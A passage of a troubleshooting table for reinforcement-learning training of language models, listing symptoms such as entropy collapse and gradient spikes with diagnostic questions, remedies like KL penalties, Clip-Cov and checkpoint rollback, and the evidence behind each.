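| Entropy and response length plunge while reward stays near zero | Broken output | How many groups contain no success? | Add or raise a KL penalty with Clip-Cov; add supervised data if successes are rare | KL penalty and Clip-Cov tested together by Verma; supervised data tested by Yang |
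| The gradient norm spikes or parsing errors increase | Broken output | What do the responses just before the change look like? | Return to an earlier checkpoint and fix the cause | Inferred |
| Entropy falls sharply while reward stays flat | Narrowing, or normal convergence | Are held-out accuracy and coverage still improving? | If not, return to a checkpoint and strengthen the entropy bonus | Tested in one run by Tai and colleagues |
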